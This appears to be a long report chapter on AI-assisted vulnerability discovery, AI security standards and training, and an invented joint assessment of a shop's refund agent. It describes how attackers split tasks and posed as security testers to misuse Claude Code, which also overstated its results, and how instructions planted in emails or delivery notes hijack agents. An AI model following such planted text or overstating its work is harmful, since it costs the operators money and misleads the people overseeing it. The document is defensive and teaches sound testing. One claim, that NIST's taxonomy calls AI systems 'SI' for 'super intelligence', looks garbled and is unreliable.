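Two days after PHP's October patches, somebody publicly disclosed another flaw that could let attackers run code. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP was preparing a fix on 19 November, almost four weeks after the disclosure. Later that day, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the new release fixed seven critical flaws. One of them existed because the PHP2Shell fix had been incomplete.

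### What AI did and what people did

AI mainly helped turn a suspicion into proof. PHP's developers had already seen signs of the memory-limit flaw, but without a demonstrated attack, they prioritized other problems. After Calif, OpenAI and Wiz showed what an attacker could do, the security team made fixing the flaw its top priority.

The companies involved disagree about how much the models contributed. Calif says that it used only publicly available models, without special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Lorenc says that Chainguard needed only its own tooling, a leading model and a basic prompt to find serious vulnerabilities in PHP. Each account suits the company that gives it, since Calif sells expertise and Lorenc had to justify releasing a fix early by arguing that anyone could find the flaw.

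The accounts are also compatible. Calif started with a program that many people had searched, and it had no reason to think the program contained a critical flaw. Chainguard knew there was something to find, so it had reason to keep looking and to take a promising result seriously. The earlier AI searches did not lead to a fix and, as far as anyone has reported, had neither a tip nor Esser's work to start from.

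People did most of the work that followed. The PHP Foundation used AI tools to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person made every decision and worked on every patch. People also chose the release date, coordinated the distributors, and published the video and the early fix.

### OpenAI's disclosure plan

OpenAI published a five-stage plan for similar cases on the day of the patches. It applies to critical flaws that affect many products at once, and Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, summarises it:

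1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and write and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix for an older version, for example, and a security company might write filters that block attacks.
3. The responders involve governments. For PHP, these included the White House, CISA and international partners.
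4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

Maintainers decide which organisations to tell about a vulnerability before it is made public. They consider whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep the information secret. Each organisation receives only what its job requires, which may be a working exploit or just the signs of an attack to look for in network logs.

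Much of this is ordinary coordinated disclosure. The plan adds more detail on the period between the repair and the public notice, when the number of people who know about the flaw grows in stages. PHP's embargo failed at this stage. Each new participant can protect more users but can also leak the flaw or, like Chainguard, decide that waiting has become too dangerous. OpenAI plans to reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaks or attackers start using it. It has asked maintainers and others how long the private period should last and how to weigh early warnings against the risk of leaks.

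Another open question is what to do about old versions that no longer receive fixes. OpenAI asks whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to regain access to systems they own but can no longer administer, so that they can patch them.

The plan assumes that maintainers have time to lead this process. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* promises that security engineers will review findings before maintainers see them, and will help write patches and tests. That could ease the overload that curl and other projects have described. OpenAI expects the number of serious findings to rise sharply in the coming months. It sells the models that find the flaws, so it benefits if people see AI mainly as a way to get ahead of attackers.

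### Criminals and spies

There is less evidence about attackers because they rarely explain how they work. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (May 2026) describes the clearest case, based on findings from Google's threat analysts. A criminal group had an exploit for a zero-day in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check many services require after a password. The group planned to use it against many targets.

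Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code was unusually tidy, with detailed help menus and tutorial-style comments, and it included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google said its own model, Gemini, had not been involved.

These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the rest. The type of flaw does fit Google's view, though. A programmer had built in a mistaken assumption about what to trust, and language models are good at finding this sort of logic error. SiliconANGLE calls this the first confirmed case, which is slightly stronger than "high confidence".

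The attack probably failed because the criminals made mistakes carrying it out. Google also alerted the tool's developer, who released a patch. Other groups used AI for parts of their work. A North Korean group sent models thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse vulnerabilities and check exploits. A group linked to China used AI agents to probe a Japanese technology company with little human supervision.

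In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more ambitious operation, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The attackers told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and gave it small tasks that looked harmless in isolation. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a few important decisions in each attack. Claude's output also overstated its results, and some of the passwords it reported did not work.

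Some outside researchers doubted that the operation was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could have used to check its account. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because choosing a target is a single step but matters more than hundreds of routine ones. Agents have since broken into AISI's simulated networks without help, which makes the claim more plausible now than it was then. But those tests can't confirm what happened in 2025.

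### A reporter finds a flaw

The most detailed account of a beginner's search is *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026). Otto, who covers cybersecurity for the news site CyberScoop but had no coding experience, describes finding a real flaw in six hours with two free AI models.

One of the models, Gemini Flash 3.8, helped him choose a target by advising him to look for widely used software that experts had searched less thoroughly than, say, Linux. He settled on WPIDE, a WordPress plugin for editing files that has more than 40,000 active installations. The model then told him what to install and what text to search for in the code. He did not understand many of the terms and followed the instructions "like directions on a map".

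Otto found a cross-site request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes the administrator did not intend. He tested it and reported it to Patchstack, a company that handles reports about WordPress plugins. Patchstack confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE number.

Otto relied on the models to work out where to look and what the code meant, and on Patchstack to confirm that the flaw was real. Without that confirmation, he would have had a plausible report that he could not fully judge, much like the ones that overloaded curl. This is also only one case, and a reporter who spent six hours finding nothing might not have written about it.

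Otto's success is consistent with the many failures in Pavur's challenge because his task was easier. He looked for a common kind of mistake in a plugin of his choice and did not have to take over anyone's server. Pavur's participants knew which flaw to use but needed an exploit that worked on one particular machine. AI seems to have made easier kinds of search possible for beginners sooner than it has made difficult exploits reliable for them.

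### Google's statistics

Individual cases can't show how common AI-assisted discovery and attacks have become. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) uses statistics on disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities. It concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find vulnerabilities, which types they find, and how fast attackers exploit them.

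Establishing that AI caused such changes is harder. The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities can rise because models find more of them, but also because more people are looking or because a project starts assigning CVE numbers to minor flaws. The records don't reliably show which tools the finder used. Even a count of the CVEs credited to an AI company, such as VulnCheck's for Anthropic, misses flaws that people like Otto find with a model and report under their own names.

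Exploitation statistics include only detected attacks. If the time between disclosure and the first known attack gets shorter, attackers may be using AI to write exploits, or defenders may be detecting attacks sooner. Google could recognise AI's role in the May case because the criminals had left extensive, tutorial-like comments in their code, which more careful attackers would delete.

A change in the types of flaw found would be more convincing evidence. For example, a rise in logic errors within the same software would be hard to explain without AI. A similar rise across all software would be less clear evidence, because people may have started to search different programs. The PHP case is firmer evidence that AI can speed up discovery, because the people involved have described how they did it, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

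### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The best argument that AI helps attackers more than defenders is that a defender has to repair every important system, while an attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable. AI makes it cheaper to find that system and write an exploit for it. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* describes how the security firm Searchlight Cyber had the model search WordPress for flaws. In just over ten hours, and for about $25, it found one and turned it into a full takeover. Michael Leland of the security company Island told Axios that the gap between defenders learning of a flaw and facing an exploit for it "is rapidly closing". Patching still depends on how quickly the machines' owners act, and many old PHP servers will never get a patch.

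One advantage for defenders is that they can search their own software first and fix it for everyone. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz gave PHP's developers more than two months to work on the flaws before the public knew about them. Once a server has a complete patch, no exploit for that flaw will work on it, however easy exploits become to develop. Attackers may have to adapt a difficult exploit to each target, as the winner of Pavur's challenge did. Companies can also search new code before they release it, when attackers have had no chance to exploit its flaws.

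On this evidence, defenders gain more than attackers when somebody maintains the software and its users install updates quickly. Old, unmaintained software favours attackers, because AI will keep finding flaws in it that nobody will repair. Most organisations run both kinds. The defenders' advantage also depends on having strong models before attackers do. That lead may be short, since Calif found one of the most serious flaws in PHP's history with models that anyone could use.

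## Standards, job roles and training for AI security

An organisation that wants to protect an AI product can use public catalogues of attacks instead of working out every possible attack itself. It can also use standards that set requirements based on these attacks, and lists of the skills its staff need. Most of these resources are voluntary, and some are still drafts.

### Catalogues of attacks

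MITRE's ATLAS lists the steps attackers take against AI systems, with case studies and countermeasures. It has the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of intrusions into ordinary networks, so security staff who know ATT&CK can learn it quickly.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a shorter list, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, for people who build products around language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and also includes data poisoning and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools or permissions than its task requires. The ranking is based on the contributors' judgement rather than a count of attacks.

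The US standards institute NIST has a taxonomy intended to give everyone the same terms. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) published a draft of its new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, on 9 November. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. EchoLeak, for example, was an attack on a model in use. The attacker wanted private data and had to be able to send an email, but didn't need to know the model's weights. A backdoor from poisoned web comments also starts with malicious text, but the attacker acts before training, so a filter on incoming email would not stop it.

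The new edition of AI 100-2 concentrates on attacks on AI agents and has a separate index for them, according to NIST (2026). It calls AI systems "SI", for "super intelligence", and is now numbered SP 2400-102, so people who search for the old name may miss it.

### Standards and legal duties

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (January 2025) came closer than a catalogue to setting a minimum standard, with 13 principles that range from staff awareness to the disposal of old models. The European standards body ETSI developed the code into a technical specification and then a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard divides duties among developers, the "system operators" who run a product, and the "data custodians" who control its data. It does not cover systems that academics build only for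 research.

The standard uses "shall" for duties and "should" for recommendations. Developers "shall" test every system they release, and operators "shall" test it again before they put it to use. Using independent testers with skills relevant to AI is only a "should", so a company can meet the standard with tests by its own staff.

Some provisions address problems that ordinary software doesn't have. Developers must tell operators about any threat they can't resolve, and operators must tell users. Lohn and Hoffman argued for much the same in 2022. Developers who train on public data must record how they obtained it, and ETSI recommends keeping the address of each page and the date. If somebody later reports that a page was poisoned, the developer can check whether the model trained on it. The standard also acknowledges that AI systems will carry a higher risk even with controls in place.

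In the United States, NIST is working on a guide, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It separates three tasks that people often treat as one: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each task, it sets priorities within NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already follow. NIST is also preparing more detailed sets of security controls for AI systems.

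Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or output by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, security measures must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article covers inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, though it does not name prompt injection.

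Under the Act, a tool that scores job applicants' CVs would normally count as high-risk, whereas an assistant that answers questions from company documents usually would not. The company that sells the CV tool must have evidence that the tool complies, but for most uses on the high-risk list, the seller may carry out the assessment itself, without an outside body. The Act requires measures "appropriate" to the risk but sets no acceptable rate of successful attacks, so the assessor must decide what rate is acceptable for a weakness that nobody can fully remove.

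| Document | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Nobody | In use; MITRE updates it |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Nobody | 2025 edition published |
| NIST taxonomy | Nobody | New edition in draft, open for comments until 18 December 2026 |
| UK Code of Practice | Nobody; it is voluntary | Published in January 2025; due for an update to match the ETSI standard |
| ETSI standard (EN 304 223) | Organisations that adopt it or agree to it in a contract | Adopted on 8 December 2025 |
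| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Nobody; it is voluntary | Preliminary draft of December 2025; NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Companies that provide high-risk AI systems in the EU | Law since 2024; the original start date for most such systems was August 2026, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone |

techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, reported the planned update of the UK code in a January 2026 article, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish the ETSI standard as their own and withdraw any conflicting standards. That deadline put no duty on companies, but customers can require their suppliers to follow the standard. AI Standards Hub, a British initiative on AI standards, suggests that organisations cite it in their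 supplier requirements.

The documents also go out of date at different rates. The ETSI standard is only a year old, but it cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which was published before companies widely used AI agents. A company that follows only the standard's references could miss much of what has since gone wrong with agents.

### What evidence an assessor would ask for

ETSI's standard requires organisations to tailor AI security training to the "specific roles and responsibilities" of their staff. It does not list acceptable evidence of this, and ETSI's separate document on assessing conformity was still in development in January, according to techUK. But it is fairly clear what a careful assessor would want to see at, for example, the company whose document assistant can send email.

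The assessor would first review a list of the roles that affect the assistant's security and the training for each. A single video for all employees would fail the requirement. The assessor would then review dated versions of the course material, because ETSI also requires regular reviews and updates. If the company's course had not changed since 2024, it would probably cover little about agents. Attendance records would show who took the course, but the assessor would need other evidence to judge whether it suited the attendees' work.

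| Role | What the training should cover | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the harness | Any text the model reads may influence how it uses its tools | A design change that followed from the training, such as a fixed list of email addresses |
| Administrator | A hijacked assistant can use every permission it has | A record of permissions the administrator removed, with reasons |
| Security analyst | An attack may cause no crash and involve no malicious program | A drill in which the analyst traced a planted instruction through the logs |
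| Employee who uses the assistant | A document can mislead the assistant | A practice report of odd behaviour that reached the right team |

The assessor could also interview a few people. A good question for a developer is how an outsider with no account on the company's systems could influence the model. Several of the data scientists whom Mink and colleagues interviewed still misunderstood this after an explanation.

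Such evidence goes out of date when the product changes. If the company adds a calendar tool or switches to another model, the results of last year's drill may no longer apply. ETSI has published another specification, TS 104 008, for organisations that want to collect evidence continuously and report on it automatically. This approach works well for facts a machine can record, such as permissions and test results, but judging whether an administrator understands the risks would be harder to automate.

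### How the skills are defined

In the United States, many employers describe security jobs with the NICE Framework, a catalogue that NIST maintains. It contains work roles, which are sets of tasks that make up a job, and competency areas, which are sets of knowledge and skills that people in various jobs may need. AI security is a competency area. It had only a title and description until December 2025, when NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements.

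The release also changed what "AI security" means. In the previous version, as CISA reproduces it, the area covered securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it, and countering the threat from AI or users with malicious intent. The new description covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, to get their benefits while limiting the risks. *Impact of AI on Cybersecurity Jobs*, a blog post by the security company Network Intelligence, says that a draft NIST put out for comment in 2025 included skill in writing prompts and in spotting mistakes in a model's output. Someone could have both of these useful skills and still be unable to test whether a model resists an attack.

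The broader definition matches NIST's aim of describing foundational knowledge of how AI and cybersecurity overlap, but it is less useful to an employer who needs a specialist.

Of the 90 statements, 38 are new and 52 (58%) were already elsewhere in the framework. This suggests that NIST sees a lot of existing security knowledge as relevant to AI, which is consistent with the amount of ordinary code in an AI product. The proportion doesn't measure how long the new material takes to learn.

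Britain has no comparable list for AI assurance yet. The UK government and the Alan Turing Institute studied what AI auditors need to know, and the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the results. All auditors need to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the sector they work in. Those who assess the technology need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems, while those who assess an organisation's governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, and one person will rarely have all of this.

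### Certificates and exercises

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, launched a certificate called Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) in 2025. Candidates must already hold CISM or CISSP, two established security qualifications. The exam covers governance, risk management, and AI technologies and controls. The certificate is for security managers, and it is reasonable evidence that a manager knows which questions to ask. An employer who wants someone to attack a model should ask applicants to demonstrate that skill.

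The UK government found it hard to judge the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that assesses certifiers. UKAS has since been working on accrediting companies that certify others against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would apply to an organisation's management system, so it would not show that a particular product can withstand an attack.

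Practical exercises are closer to the actual work. In Gandalf, a free online game from the security company Lakera, players try to make a language model reveal a password, and the defences get stronger with each level. Players soon learn that blocking certain words is a weak defence. But the game leaves out most of what made EchoLeak possible, such as its reliance on a search that mixed outside emails with internal files, and on a list of approved web addresses. A company could cover those parts too with an exercise on a copy of its own product, but somebody would have to build it and keep it up to date.

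According to the roadmap, assurance firms mostly train auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use to them. In-house training can closely match a firm's work, but customers have difficulty comparing it across firms because each firm decides what a competent auditor should know.

Taking a course, passing an exam or enjoying an exercise is weak evidence that someone will find more vulnerabilities afterwards. For example, Kakkad and colleagues found that capture-the-flag challenges changed some students' opinions, but they could not tell whether the students' skills had improved because nobody had tested the students beforehand.

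A better study would randomly assign security staff to take a course now or later. Some months afterwards, both groups would test an unfamiliar AI product containing planted code flaws and model weaknesses. Assessors who did not know who had taken the course would count the valid findings and false alarms. This would cost far more than a questionnaire. Without such results, an employer should treat a certificate as a sign of what someone has studied. ETSI's standard likewise requires organisations to provide training but not to measure its effect.

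### Four ways to staff the work

An organisation can teach its security staff about machine learning, teach its developers about security, put both in one team, or hire outsiders.

| Option | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Train security staff in machine learning | They already know how attackers think, how to limit permissions and how to respond to a breach | They may trust a well-known toolkit too much, or take a few failed attacks as proof that a model is safe |
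| Train developers in security | They know the system best and can change the design or the training data early on | They would be judging their own work, and many see security as someone else's job |
| Form a mixed team | It can follow an attack that passes through both the model and ordinary software | It needs scarce people, a shared vocabulary and someone with authority to act on the findings |
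| Hire outside assessors | They are more independent and have seen many systems | They are in short supply, may not get enough information, and leave when the contract ends |

Training security staff is probably the best start for a company that rents a model and builds a product around it. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* points out that most organisations buy AI instead of building it. Companies that rent a model can't change its weights, so their main defences are permissions, separation of data and monitoring, which security staff already understand. These staff still need to learn that a model that usually refuses a request may not always do so, and that an attack may work on the fiftieth attempt.

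At a company that trains its own models, only the developers can trace a suspicious document in the training data or judge how retraining would affect the model's accuracy. ETSI requires organisations to train developers in secure coding and design for AI. But a developer whose bonus depends on accuracy and release dates has a reason to overlook a weakness, and a course won't change that, so somebody else should decide whether the product is safe enough to release.

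EchoLeak is a good argument for mixed teams, because a web tester or a machine-learning specialist working alone would probably have missed part of the danger. It shows that some attacks involve both fields, but not how many do, and a mixed team is expensive if most flaws turn out to be ordinary. A small company could have its security tester and its developer work together for a week before each major release.

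### The shortage of outside assessors

Hiring outside firms does not get around the shortage of expertise, because those firms have to recruit the same scarce people. The UK government's roadmap reports that assurance firms, especially small ones, struggle to attract and keep staff with the right skills. It is unclear which combination of skills those staff need, and no qualification is designed to teach it.

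The size of the UK's AI assurance industry overstates how many people are available for AI security work. The roadmap estimates that the industry employed about 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It mentions more than 524 companies in one place and 161 UK-based firms in another without explaining the difference. These figures cover all AI assurance, including checks for bias and legal compliance. Independent firms are a fairly small part of the market, and only some of their staff could test whether an assistant resists prompt injection.

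Outside assessors also need access to the training data, the model's parameters, records of changes, or only some documents, depending on the job. An assessor who gets only documents can check that a company has a policy but can say little about how the model behaves. Customers may refuse access because the material is commercially sensitive, and they may be right to worry, since every extra copy of a model or its data could be stolen. One solution is a secure environment in which assessors can run tests without taking anything away, which the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted.

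To improve quality, the government considered certifying individual assessors, certifying their procedures, or accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because the standards for procedures and firms were not mature enough. Fixed procedures also risk going out of date. In conventional security, product certification under the Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey, and AI companies now often replace a model within that time.

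Progress since then has been slow. techUK's *One year on*, the announcement of a meeting in September 2026, describes work on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and guidance on what information developers should share. But there was still no agreed framework, professional body or clear career path. The government had planned to open an £11 million fund for new assurance methods in spring 2026, but techUK's announcement still refers to the fund "as it opens for applications", so the opening seems to have been delayed.

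Both techUK and the government want the industry to grow, and their evidence of a shortage comes largely from firms that would benefit from public support. A shortage is still plausible because it fits what the earlier interviews and surveys found among developers and security staff. techUK also reports rising demand, as investors, insurers and corporate buyers have begun to ask for evidence of assurance.

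### Access to restricted models

A skilled tester may also need a model that will help with attacks. AI companies restrict this help because a penetration tester and a criminal can send the same request. Checking who the user is gives a company some information that isn't in the request.

Organisations have to apply for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which started in February 2026, also let individuals verify their identity to get fewer refusals.

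Vetting is easier for large companies with a security department, a legal team and a known name than for volunteers who maintain small programs, independent researchers without a track record, or students. A small firm may have a good reason to seek access but nobody to handle the application. People in countries that a provider does not serve may be unable to apply. The AI companies also decide who counts as a legitimate defender, even though some applicants will want to examine those companies' own products.

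Those left out can still find flaws. Calif found and exploited the PHP flaws with models on general release, and Otto found his WordPress flaw with free ones. But safeguards can hinder a tester who has to prove that a flaw is dangerous, as OpenAI's filters did in the ExploitGym tests. Without a demonstration, maintainers may put off the repair, as PHP's did.

A company can also share a restricted model's findings without giving access to the model. Anthropic's OSS Scanner does this for open-source maintainers, so they don't need to be trusted with an attack tool. They still have to triage the reports and can't direct the search as an expert user could. Anyone, including criminals, can use models with public weights without being vetted.

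Access to AI models affects the quality of outside assessors' work. A firm that tests a customer's network with a weaker model than attackers have may report that the network is safe when it is not. If vetting for access favours well-known companies, it could also exclude the small assurance firms that the British government is trying to encourage.

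## A joint security assessment of an AI system, step by step

An invented example shows how a security tester and a machine-learning engineer might work together. An online shop that sells kitchenware has an AI agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders, writes replies and can issue refunds. The agent runs on a rented model. The owner wants to know whether the agent can issue refunds without an employee checking each one, and hires the two specialists to find out within two weeks.

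OWASP's *AI security testing*, an online guide, recommends teams with both kinds of expertise. It lists eight steps, from setting the scope to retesting after repairs, and the two assessors follow roughly the same order.

### The claims

The owner's first idea is to claim that nobody can trick the agent into giving away money. This is too broad, because a customer who falsely reports a broken bowl can trick an employee too, and the shop already accepts some losses from such lies. The owner and the assessors settle on four narrower claims:

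1. The agent refunds only orders that belong to the sender of the email, and never more than the customer paid.
2. It refunds no more than £50 on an order unless an employee approves.
3. It does not reveal one customer's details to another.
4. Instructions hidden in a message do not make it grant a refund that the shop's policy forbids.

The tester would look for code that enforces the first two claims, and the engineer would measure how often the model breaks the last two. The owner has to decide how much failure is acceptable, since that depends on the shop's finances, and concludes that the shop could bear a loss of £500 a day. OWASP likewise judges tests by harm, so a test fails if the damage from a successful attack is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. A serious outcome still matters even if it was rare in testing.

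### A map of data and permissions

| Part of the system | What it contains or can do | Can an outsider influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Emails, photos and other attachments | Yes, by sending an email |
| Orders database | Names, addresses, purchases, delivery notes | Yes, customers write the delivery notes |
| Standing instructions | The shop's refund policy | No |
| Refund tool | Sends an order number, an amount and a reason to the payment service | Only through the model |
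| Payment account | Can refund any order from the past year | Only through the refund tool |
| Email tool | Can write to any address | Only through the model |

The tester notices that the payment account and the email tool can do far more than the agent needs, and the engineer sees that whatever the agent looks up goes into the same prompt as the standing instructions.

The tester and the engineer discover the problem with the delivery notes only when they compare their lists. The tester had marked the database as internal because only the shop's software can write to it, and the engineer took "internal" to mean that no outsider had written the contents. But customers type the notes at checkout, so the notes are no more trustworthy than an email. Following OWASP's advice to list every place where outside text can enter, including the output of tools, would have exposed the mistake.

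### Threats and division of work

The assessors narrow the long list of threats in public attack catalogues to those that apply to the shop. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, a photo or a delivery note, forge a sender's address, or pressure the agent over several messages until it complies. They could also send so many requests that the employee who approves refunds stops reading them carefully. The assessors can't inspect the rented model's training data, so they record data poisoning as untested.

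*Agentic Security* (2026) divides the work of a small penetration-testing team into four jobs, which suit the shop well.

| Job | Who leads | What the other person adds |
|---|---|---|
| Read the refund code | Security tester | The engineer marks every value that the model supplies |
| Attack the running website and mail server | Security tester | The engineer points out which text later reaches the model |
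| Attack the model | Machine-learning engineer | The tester knows which actions a criminal could profit from |
| Combine small flaws into one attack | Both | Each explains what they had expected the other's part to stop |

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the field differently, into the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and behaviour in operation. The last area prompts the assessors to check whether an employee would notice an attack from the shop's logs, which neither had planned to do.

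### Testing the refund code without the model

Ordinary code, which the assessors call the gate, checks each of the model's refund requests before it reaches the payment service. The assessors first send the agent 50 normal emails to confirm that it grants and refuses the right refunds. OWASP points out that without this test, they couldn't tell whether an attack defeated a safeguard or the safeguard never worked.

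The tester then bypasses the model and sends refund requests straight to the gate, as OWASP also recommends. The gate rejects amounts above the order's price, but it accepts a request to refund a different customer's order and a refund of £400. The £50 limit exists only in the model's standing instructions. An engineer who tested only by email might have seen the model stay within the limit every time and concluded that the limit worked.

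The tester and the engineer find another flaw together. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, but the gate doesn't check this limit if the refund reason is "faulty product". The tester thinks this is a sensible business rule, but the engineer knows that the model chooses the reason after reading the customer's email, so an attacker can influence the choice.

A gate can be badly written, so it needs its own test. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared four gates on 33 variants of attacks that would otherwise have worked. A simple list of permitted tools let 27 through. Basic checks on the details of each request let 18 through, and more careful checks let 6 through. A gate that permitted only the actions needed for the user's current task let 1 through.

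### Testing the model

The assessors attack the model in a copy of the product that has fake payments but the same model version, instructions, permissions and filters as the real one. The engineer prepares 300 attacks, 60 of which use delivery notes.

After each trial, a program checks the test payment account for a forbidden refund, because the agent's reply would be poor evidence of one. *GreyZone* (2026) warns that a reply can seem to comply with an attack when the action never happened, and that real effects may not show up in the reply. Dziemian and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a hijacked assistant that marks an email about an urgent deadline as read and then leaves it out of a normal-looking summary for its user. In most scenarios of their competition, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model checked its final answer.

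Six of the 300 attacks on the shop's agent succeed, or 2%. All six use delivery notes, so the success rate is 10% for delivery notes and zero for everything else. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* recommends reporting results for each harmful task as well as the average, because tasks differ in how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do. The engineer might have reported only the 2%, which looks tolerable. The tester adds that anyone can retry as often as they like by placing another cheap order with a new note.

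### Repairs

The shop's developer makes the gate check that the order belongs to the sender, and moves the £50 limit from the standing instructions into the gate. A late refund for a faulty product now needs an employee's approval. The email tool can reply only to the sender, and the mail server rejects forged addresses.

The engineer wants to tell the model to ignore instructions in the delivery notes, but that would probably make the attacks succeed less often without stopping them all. The tester wants to delete the notes, but couriers need them. They then realize that the agent never needs to read the notes, so the developer stops the harness from including them in the prompt. The assessors rerun the 50 ordinary emails to check that the agent is still useful, because one that refused every refund would also resist all the attacks.

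### What a clean retest shows

The tester reads the new ownership check, which compares the customer number on the order with the sender's, and confirms in a few trials that it works. The assessors can be fairly sure that it also works for orders they didn't try, because every request goes through the same comparison.

The model needs more trials. The six successful attacks now fail, but that shows only that the repair stops those six. The engineer therefore prepares 300 new attacks, and none succeeds. If each attack had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

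(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 300 = 1%

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If the complication has not occurred in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The rule works for more than about 30 cases.

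A rate of 1% is high for an attacker who can keep trying. With 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 attacks would get through 300 trials without a failure 74% of the time. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, the assessors would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

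The usual standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), is unsuitable here because it gives zero when no attempt succeeds, which would wrongly imply that 300 trials had proved the agent invulnerable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Assessors should also name the method they used. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports no successes in 140 trials and an upper bound of 2.60%, whereas 3/140 is about 2.1%. Saban's bound is slightly higher because the interval is two-sided, leaving 2.5% at each end.

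The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the engineer had written only 30 different emails and sent each one ten times. If the wording decides the outcome, the shop has 30 useful trials and an upper bound of about 10%. When every trial fails, the results can't show how similar the repeats are, so it is safer to count the wordings. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends error estimates that allow for related items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) adds that these estimates tend to be too small when the items come from only a few sources, and many tests of language models have between two and ten sources. Even 300 different emails could be closely related if one person or one model wrote them all.

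An attacker's attempts aren't fully independent either. CAISI attempted five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%. Nearly every attempt at some tasks evidently failed. The 63% figure for the shop is therefore more accurate for an attacker who keeps changing the attack than for one who sends the same email 100 times.

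### AI tools and the cost of checking them

An AI agent can help the tester by reading the refund code, and would have a good chance of spotting the missing ownership check. It can also help the engineer write varied attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a more automated approach, in which operators described 68 goals in plain language and an agent chose the attack methods and the scoring without anyone writing code. However, the same model, Kimi K2, produced the attacks and judged whether they had worked, so any blind spot could have affected both jobs.

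The shop's assessors can count forbidden refunds automatically, but testing the third claim requires judging whether a reply reveals another customer's details. The 2025 study *Bridging AI and Software Security* offers some support for using a model as the judge. A model graded 3,250 tests, and human experts checked 300 of them. Their agreement score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

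That is good agreement, but it may not be enough for a claim about rare failures. If the assessors check 100 of the judge's "no leak" verdicts and find no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. The judge could then have missed up to nine leaks in 300 trials, and the claim of at most 1% would not hold. So the assessors decide to read all 300 replies.

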